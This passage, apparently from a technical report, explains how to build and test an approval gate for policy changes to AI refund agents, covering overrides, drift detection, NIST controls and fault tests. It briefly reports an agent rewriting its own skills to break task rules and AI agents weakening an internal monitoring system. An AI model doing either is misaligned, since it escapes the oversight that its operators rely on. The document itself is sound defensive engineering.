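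Each expansion of the trial loosens the policy further. If the gate extended the limit to all eligible accounts because no alarm had sounded, it would again treat silence as consent. The gate should score the whole schedule by its final stage. For this draft, that stage has a possible loss of $2 million, so the schedule needs two signatures. Otherwise, the head of refunds could be the only person to approve the first stage, scored at $100,000, and the later stages would take effect without the finance director's approval.

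Urgent restrictions need much shorter stages. During the photograph fraud, every hour of delay costs $1,900, so the gate might test the restriction on a few requests for ten minutes before applying it to the rest.

### Pre-authorized ranges

When the head of refunds signs a pre-authorized range, she saves time on all changes, including those outside the range. If such ranges covered 12 of the 30 loosening drafts in a week, those 12 would take effect within seconds, and the average time for the other 18 would fall from 28 hours to 9.

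For store-credit refunds, the signed range could contain these terms:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Limits | Between $200 and $300, for customers of more than a year |
| Pace | At most $20 a week |
| Required test | A replay of recent requests pays less than $500 a week on refunds that staff refused as fraud |
| Suspension | No further increases if the fraud rate doubles |
| Expiry | After 90 days, the limit returns to $200 unless she renews the range |

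The gate has to score the range at its most dangerous point, because the proposer may move there and stay. At $300, the change would cover about 133 extra requests a week and score $16,000 on the earlier formula, so the range needs her signature. With the limit on pace, the proposer would need five weeks to reach $300, which gives staff time to notice a problem.

Ranges can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose a second range lets the proposer reduce the required account age from a year to six months. On its own, that changes nothing, because every customer already qualifies for $200. But if the limit is $300, the shorter period raises the number of extra requests from 133 to 233 a week and the score from $16,000 to $28,000. Whenever someone signs a new range, the gate should calculate the worst combination of all active ranges.

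US medical-device law formalizes this arrangement. A manufacturer normally has to submit a significant change to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling the modified device. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" for a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

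In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe their planned modifications, explain how they will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a plan might allow a company to release an image-reading program retrained on new scans only if the new version passes specified accuracy tests. The refund firm's required test serves the same purpose, because a $260 limit can be within the range and still be a bad idea that week.

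The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, Article 43(4) does not count a change as a substantial modification if the provider determined it by the time of the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

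The FDA reviews a manufacturer's planned changes itself, whereas the AI Act lets providers assess their own for most of the uses listed in Annex III. The refund firm should follow the FDA's approach, because the team that runs the proposer would benefit from wide ranges. That team can suggest a range, but the head of refunds should decide on it, together with the finance director if the worst case exceeds $150,000.

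A range can also become outdated. One that was cautious in March may be generous in November, when holiday shopping doubles the number of requests. An expiry date prompts a review, but only if renewal requires a real decision. If one click can renew every range, the firm will again have approvals that nobody reads.

### Temporary restrictions and on-call reviewers

Ranges work for changes people can foresee, but nobody had written one for duplicate photographs of damaged parcels. For new threats, the gate could let a tightening change take effect at once, for a limited time. A 72-hour restriction that started at 6 p.m. on Friday would last until 6 p.m. on Monday, giving the head of refunds a full working day to make it permanent or cancel it. If the suspicion of fraud was wrong, the restriction would waste at most $7,200 in staff time and delays, far less than the losses from the fraud.

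A temporary restriction like this can become permanent without anyone's approval if the proposer keeps renewing it. The gate should therefore allow one automatic period and require a signature for any extension, even one with a new name or slightly different wording. An attacker could also provoke restrictions, for instance by submitting obvious fakes until the agents stop accepting photographs from honest customers. The firm could limit that damage by capping the share of requests that temporary restrictions can send to staff. Once it reached the cap, a person would have to decide which restrictions to keep.

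An on-call reviewer can be that person outside office hours. If someone had answered the photograph draft within 30 minutes, the ring would have collected about $950. Unlike a temporary restriction, on-call cover also helps with changes that loosen a policy.

On-call review risks a poor decision because the reviewer may be deciding at 3 a.m. and may know little about refunds. The firm can limit that risk by letting the on-call reviewer approve only changes that expire the next working day and could lose no more than a set amount. Larger changes would go to a second person by phone. The firm also has to limit what wakes the reviewer, who will soon treat the alerts as routine if the proposer marks 20 drafts a week as urgent. The gate should set urgency by the estimated cost of waiting until morning, not by the proposer's label.

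### Emergency overrides

A policy change to refund customers for the recalled heaters before they return them cannot wait for normal review. If no range or on-call rule covers the change, it needs an emergency override.

Marín and Chaudhary object to overrides because if operators can relax a system's defenses while it is running, so can a thief with an operator's password, a dishonest employee, or anyone who benefits from a badly configured permission. The defenses would still appear to be on after an attacker had loosened them. Their RiskGate design therefore has no emergency route for relaxing its thresholds.

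The danger is real, and RiskGate only partly avoids it. RiskGate can only tighten restrictions, so people have to correct it when it is too strict, and someone could steal their credentials. It also includes a learning algorithm that tries different detection thresholds and favors those with the best results, which the paper describes as a slow route to less restriction. The algorithm's scoring penalizes a false alarm twice as heavily as a missed anomaly, which could push it toward looser thresholds. A logged decision by a named person seems easier to defend than loosening by this algorithm.

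Excessive strictness can also cause permanent harm, such as a house fire. If the firm provides no override, staff worried about a fire will probably improvise a workaround, such as asking an engineer to edit the live database. Such a change would have no expiry date and might leave no record.

The better reply to the objection is to limit what a stolen override could do. In the refund firm, the override could work as follows:

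- A manager uses a physical security key reserved for emergencies, and the gate immediately alerts the finance director and the security team.
- The override can change one refund rule and release at most $50,000 in total. It cannot alter the gate's settings or its logs.
- The change lapses after 48 hours unless the normal reviewers authorize it.
- Someone other than the manager who used the override reviews it.

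Paying for 200 recalled heaters at $80 each would cost $16,000, well within the cap. The 48-hour limit applies the fail-closed principle to the later review, so a change that nobody reviews expires instead of becoming permanent. The reviewer should also check whether the emergency was genuine, because a change that has already worked for two days is easy to approve.

The FCA review found that financial firms made more than 33,000 emergency changes in 2019 and that 1.5% of them caused a new incident, slightly below the 1.6% for all changes. The 1.5% figure may understate the risk because, as the regulator points out, an incident was often already open when engineers made an emergency change, so a further fault may not have counted as a new one. The data also concern technical failures, which people tend to notice sooner than fraud.

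The same review shows how an exception can become routine. Emergency changes usually made up 3% to 5% of the total, but some firms put almost 20% of their changes in that category. The refund firm should count its overrides every month and investigate any increase, because people may be abusing the emergency label or the regular process may be too slow. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends making the regular process fast and reliable enough to handle emergencies too, which would leave fewer reasons to use an override.

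An override can also fail during an emergency. During Cloudflare's two outages, security controls kept engineers from the tools they needed for repairs. In November, some customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page depended on a Cloudflare service that was down. Cloudflare has since built backup authorization routes for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill in April 2026. The refund firm's override should work without the approval service or the company's login system. It also needs its own backup log, since the gate blocks changes it cannot record. The managers who hold the keys should practice using them.

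## Checking that the gate covers every route and refuses when it should

The refund firm's gate can refuse only the changes that reach it. An engineer with an old database password could raise the $200 limit directly, and so could a program that nobody thought of as a proposer. Whoever checks the gate has to find every way to change what the agents may do, then make parts of the gate fail on purpose to see whether it still refuses changes.

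### An inventory of everything that acts as policy

A firm can start with an outcome it wants to prevent and work backward to the changes that could cause it. If an agent pays a $450 refund without asking anyone, for example, the cause could be a higher limit, a new name on a list of trusted customers, or an extra sentence in the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions that developers give a language model).

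| What acts as policy | Example in the refund firm | How it could change outside the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule text and numeric limits | The $200 limit | An engineer edits the live database |
| Exception lists | Customers whose refunds skip the fraud check | Support staff add a name |
| System prompts | "Accept a clear photograph as proof of damage" | A developer ships new wording with a software release |
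| Instructions an agent saves for itself | A note that one courier's claims need no checking | The agent writes the note |
| The model and the documents it searches | The model that reads photographs | The vendor updates it |
| Monitoring settings | An alert after five refunds to one address | Someone raises five to 50 to reduce false alarms |
| Tests | The replay that every draft must pass | A developer deletes a failing case |
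| The gate's own configuration | Thresholds and the list of reviewers | An administrator edits a file |

For each row, the firm should list every person, program and credential that can make the edit. It can then send those edits through the gate or remove the access. Where neither is possible, as with a vendor's model, the firm has to watch for changes instead.

Prompts are easy to leave out of the gate's coverage because they look like ordinary text rather than settings. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposed framework for tracking risk in AI agents, treats any edit to a system prompt as a change to the model itself that requires new validation. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) also calls for approval logs for changes to prompts and to the settings that control how a model generates text. A solver cannot prove that a new prompt only tightens the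 rules, so the gate should treat every prompt edit as if it loosens them.

Instructions that an agent saves for itself are a newer route for policy changes. Zabolotnii describes an open-source agent system that kept skills the model had written for itself and refined them without review. One of those skills broke the rules of the agent's task, and later refinements made it more effective. This is a single reported incident, but it shows that an agent can change its own working rules without submitting a draft.

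The inventory should include monitoring settings because changing them can hide every other change. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during coding tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

People also loosen rules when it takes them only a moment. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had added a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission request, according to Anthropic, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Such rules can be much broader than they look. 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can run other commands.

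The figures show how fast permissions can widen when nobody reviews new rules, but they don't measure misuse, because those users were entitled to change their own settings. Claude Code's automatic mode now ignores allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, since the commands they cover would otherwise skip its safety classifier. Similarly, the refund firm's enforcement component could ignore any exception that lacks a valid authorization, so that an exception added by a route that bypasses the gate would have no effect.

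### Finding changes that bypassed the gate

Even a careful inventory will miss something, so the firm also needs a way to detect unauthorized changes. Each time the gate applies a change, it can store a hash of the whole resulting policy. A separate program then computes the hash of the live policy and compares the two. If they differ, something has changed the policy without going through the gate.

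KYA uses this method to catch what Quadri calls "definition drift", an edit to an approved agent that does not trigger a new review. The hash covers 18 fields, including the system prompt, tools, model and access level. When the hash changes, KYA reports which fields differ, records the event and prompts an operator to review it.

The less often the program compares the hashes, the more damage a hidden change can do. If the refund firm compared them once a night, an unauthorized $500 limit could release about $28,600 before anyone knew. *Recursive Governance* recommends comparing the approved prompt's hash with the running one every time the agent starts a task, and suspending the agent if they don't match. That removes the overnight delay, but it also lets anyone who can change a single character of the prompt shut down the refund desk.

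If a solver can compare the rules, the response can be milder. The enforcement component can allow only the refunds that both the approved and the altered policy allow, and alert a person. This is safer than restoring the approved version, because the unauthorized edit may have been an engineer's attempt to stop a fraud. For a prompt, where it isn't possible to compute this overlap, the firm should restore the approved text.

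The comparison fails if one account can write to both the policy and the stored hash, so the two need separate credentials. The program also has to read the policy that the enforcement component has loaded, because a file on disk may still contain the $200 limit while the running software uses $500.

A reviewer who sees a mismatch also needs to know what happened. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a structured list of an agent's parts, with separate fields for its tools, autonomy, memory, approvals, logging and model. In a test with 33 planted changes, a program that compared two versions of the list found and correctly classified all 33. The test covered changes to listed fields, so it supports keeping such a list but does not show that the list is complete.

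KYA's hash does not cover changes that leave every field as it was. Quadri names three: a vendor's model starts to behave differently, a tool's surroundings change, or the documents that an agent searches change. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* suggests recording the version of the document index and watching for signs that the vendor has switched models. The refund firm could also give its agents the same 200 sample claims every morning, some with faked photographs, and investigate if the agents start paying more of them.

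### What the NIST controls ask for

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* covers much of this topic. Federal agencies use this catalog from NIST, the US standards agency, to protect their systems. NIST published the current revision in 2020 and a minor update in August 2025.

NIST SP 800-53's control on configuration changes, CM-3, requires an organization to decide which kinds of change it will control, approve or refuse each one, and keep records. A committee could meet that requirement manually. A supplement, CM-3(1), comes closest to a fail-closed gate because it requires automated tools to block changes until the designated people approve them. The tools must also highlight proposals that nobody has decided within a set time, so that good drafts don't wait unnoticed. Two further supplements call for regular reviews to find unauthorized changes and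 for automatic responses to them, such as an alert or a halt to some functions.

CM-5 limits who can make changes. Its supplement CM-5(4) requires two qualified people to approve and implement changes to components the organization selects, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. The refund firm needs this rule most for the gate's own code and reviewer list. The engineers who maintain the gate can alter both, and the gate cannot prevent it, so no engineer should be able to make those changes alone.

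The catalog leaves many blanks for each organization to fill in, including the approvers, the time limits and the components that need two people. A firm could list its firewall settings as controlled changes, leave out its system prompts, and still claim to follow CM-3. An assessor should therefore compare the firm's list of controlled changes with the inventory, row by row.

### Breaking the gate on purpose

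*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes two gates that were nominally in place but did not work. The first was the hook that a missing program had disabled. It was supposed to prevent an AI agent from changing code until someone had reproduced the fault that the change would fix. The project then documented the hook as failing open instead of counting its installation as protection. The second was an approval queue for decisions reserved for people. Scripts could bypass it because components were missing, and weak checks on how the software built its commands meant that the command that ran might differ from the one a person had reviewed.

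Neither fault would show up while everything worked. The book recommends using a contained environment to remove each of a gate's dependencies in turn and confirm that a rejected action cannot run by any path. On the live system, a failed test could cause a real incident. NIST's catalog similarly describes a physically or logically separate test environment whose activities cannot affect live operations.

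The refund firm would copy its gate, database and enforcement component into a test environment. A tester would submit the $500 draft, break one dependency, and then request a $450 refund for a two-year-old account. If the request goes to staff, the old limit is still in force. This is a better check than reading the gate's log, which could record a refusal even though the change had taken effect.

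| Fault | How to create it | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reply | Delay the signature service beyond its time limit | The code treats a timeout as success |
| Partial reply | Cut off the list of reviewers halfway | The gate no longer sees that a second signature is necessary |
| Corrupted data | Alter the stored draft after the reviewer signs | The gate never compares the hashes |
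| Stale data | Give the gate yesterday's copy of the live rule | The final check does not read the current rule |
| Missing program | Delete the program that runs the replay | A test that never ran counts as a pass |
| False verdict | Change one check's answer from "refuse" to "pass" | Nothing outside the gate notices the wrong change |
| Simultaneous requests | Submit one authorization from several processes at once | The gate accepts it twice |
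| Another route | Try to edit the rule with every account in the inventory | An account has write access that it should not have |

Many of these faults come from *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026), which includes a library of faults for testing AI agents. Under its framework, a fault is contained only if the system detects it, responds suitably and still produces an acceptable result. By that standard, a gate that refuses a change but raises no alarm has only partly passed.

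The tester should also keep a separate log of the faults. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) places small programs between an agent and its tools, model and safety checks. These programs cause the faults and record each one as it happens. Without such a log, a tester cannot tell whether the gate withstood a fault or the fault never occurred.

The tests must include requests that the gate should approve, because a gate that has lost its database connection will refuse everything and pass every refusal test. Wang therefore included valid requests alongside altered, expired and unsigned ones in a trial of the ZeroGate design. The trial also had eight processes compete for a shared allowance of three actions, and the gate admitted three and denied five.

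Tests should also check whether people can use the powers they have been given. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises using the ordinary account of the person responsible, because an administrator's demonstration may succeed where that person would fail. The head of refunds should use her own account to refuse a draft while a tester tries to apply it by other means. The tester can also ask her what she thinks a refusal does. If she believes it stops all similar drafts, but the proposer can submit a slightly different one an hour later, the firm has found a problem that no fault test would reveal.

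### Checking that the tests can fail

A test suite that always passes may contain a bug that hides failures. Soni's Antahkarana therefore requires the checking program to catch deliberately broken versions of the system.

Antahkarana's checker works on a model, meaning a simplified description of how the software moves between states. It examines all 291 states that the model can reach and confirms that none of them allows an action without a valid permission token. Soni then wrote broken variants of the model. One let an action bypass the control, another let an agent keep acting after a supervisor had stopped it, and a third let an agent use the same token twice. The checker found the shortest path to each violation, which took 4, 8 and 5 steps respectively. The automatic test suite fails unless the checker reproduces these results.

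The model could still differ from the software that runs. To detect differences, Antahkarana replays execution records through the model and fails the build if the model rejects one. The model accepted a million synthetic records of legal behavior and rejected a handmade record of a bypass. Soni acknowledges that the proof covers only a small model of the coordination logic and leaves out the learned scoring that rates each action's risk.

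The refund firm can use the idea without a formal model. For each check in the gate, it makes a copy of the gate without that check and runs the full test suite on the copy. If the copy without an expiry check passes, the suite has no working test for expired authorizations. The firm should repeat this whenever it changes the gate or the tests.

### How much a run of successful tests proves

Suppose the firm runs 60 fault tests and the gate refuses correctly every time. A gate that fails in a fraction *f* of such situations would pass *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If the failure rate were 5%, the gate would pass all 60 tests with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. Setting (1 − *f*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate, which is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

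| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether 4.9% is acceptable depends on how often faults occur while a serious draft is waiting. If a dependency breaks 24 times a year at such moments, a 4.9% failure rate would let through about one unauthorized change a year. A 1% rate would let through about one every four years. Automated tests cost little to run, so a firm whose drafts can lose $2 million has little reason to stop at 60 tests.

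The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real faults. If the software always responds the same way, running an identical test 60 times gives no more information than running it once. Wang makes a similar point about the ZeroGate trial, which recorded only one history for each of its ten scenarios and so gives no estimate of how often the gate would fail. The refund firm should vary which dependency breaks, when it breaks and which draft is involved. Repetition helps most with simultaneous requests, because small timing differences can change the result.

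Where the gate follows fixed logic, a program should test every combination of state and input, as Antahkarana's checker does, rather than a sample. Random tests can then cover networks, databases and timing. If any test fails, the firm should repair the gate, keep the failing case as a permanent test and restart the count of successful tests, since the earlier ones ran on a different version of the software.

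### Signs of decay

A gate that passes every fault test can still lose its value if people stop using it properly. The firm can watch for this using figures the gate already collects.

| Sign | What to measure each month | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals within seconds | Share of approvals less than two minutes after the reviewer opened the draft | She had already studied the draft elsewhere |
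| Rising thresholds | How many recent drafts would have needed a person under the original thresholds | Outcomes show that fewer drafts are wrong |
| Changes split to stay under a limit | Drafts that score just below the threshold, compared with those just above it | Small changes are more common than large ones |
| Frequent overrides | Overrides per hundred changes, and the share that normal reviewers later confirm | The firm had an unusual run of emergencies |
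| Growing expiries | Share of drafts that expire before anyone opens them | The proposer submitted duplicates |

Quick approval by itself is the weakest sign of careless review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that speed is not negligence and that familiarity can reflect real expertise, so such signals should be used to decide where to look more closely. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a planted dangerous command, so if the head of refunds approves half her drafts within two minutes, the firm should send her more drafts with planted faults. The share she catches will show whether she reviews carefully better than her speed does.

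If a proposer splits large changes to stay below the review threshold, its drafts will cluster just under that threshold. Suppose reviews are required at $10,000, and in one quarter 24 drafts score between $9,000 and $10,000 while only 6 score between $10,000 and $11,000. If each of these drafts were equally likely to fall on either side, 24 or more of the 30 would fall below $10,000 only about once in 1,400 quarters. The gate's running total for each permission should catch repeated increases to one limit, so a cluster like this suggests that the proposer is spreading a larger change across several permissions, or that somebody has tuned the proposer to avoid review.

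When expiries keep rising, staff may tire of waiting and bypass the gate. This has probably happened if expiries rise for several months and then the number of submitted drafts falls while hash mismatches increase. The remedy is more reviewing capacity as well as tighter access.

A gate can also seem to improve as it weakens, because it makes decisions faster and annoys fewer people. For AI agents, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends an alert when user satisfaction is high while bypasses of safety filters or leaks of personal data increase. The refund firm could likewise investigate if waiting times fall while more approved changes are later reversed.

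All these rates should be calculated over every proposed change, including those that reviewers refused or never answered. If the firm counts only changes that took effect, the proposer looks more reliable than it is. KYA also compares how much human oversight each agent's configuration specifies with how much took place, and flags an agent when the two differ. At the refund firm, every change above the threshold should have the required signatures, so even one without them is a fault to repair at once.

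### Records an auditor should ask for

It is better for an auditor to start from the payments than from the list of approvals, which shows only the changes that went through the gate. For example, the auditor might pick a $450 refund from last March and ask which version of the rule allowed it, who authorized that version and on what evidence. Soni describes this kind of trace in Antahkarana. It runs from the evidence behind each adopted change to the test report, then to the person or automatic rule that accepted the change, and then to the policy version in force for every later decision.

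To follow that trail and check the controls around it, the auditor needs these records:

- the dated inventory, with everyone and everything that can edit each item
- every draft, including refused and expired ones, with its evidence, impact score and check results
- each authorization, with the exact text and hash, the rule version it replaced, the reviewer's identity, and the times when she opened and signed it
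- the identity of the program that applied the change, and the system where it did so
- every earlier version of the policy and the dates when it was in force
- the results of the hash comparisons, with the response to each mismatch
- every change to a threshold or to an estimate behind it, with the reasons and signatures
- each emergency override, with its owner, reason, scope, the evidence available at the time and the later review
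- the fault tests, with the version of the gate, the log of injected faults and the results for the deliberately broken copies

Organizations can also use earlier policy versions to reverse a bad change, and NIST's catalog calls for keeping them for this purpose. Each organization sets the number of versions and the retention period. *Recursive Governance* gives seven years as a typical retention period for the models behind some capital calculations, and says the log should be open to a risk team independent of the business unit running the agent.

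The auditor also has to know that nobody has rewritten the records. KYA links them in a chain by computing each record's code from its contents, a secret key and the previous record's code, so altering an old record breaks the chain from that point. Anyone with the key can verify the chain but could also forge a new one, and Quadri leaves protection against that for future work. The refund firm can reduce the risk by sending the latest code to its outside auditor every day, because a rewritten chain would no longer match the auditor's copy. When the firm deletes old records at the end of their retention period, KYA's verifier reports the deletion separately from tampering.
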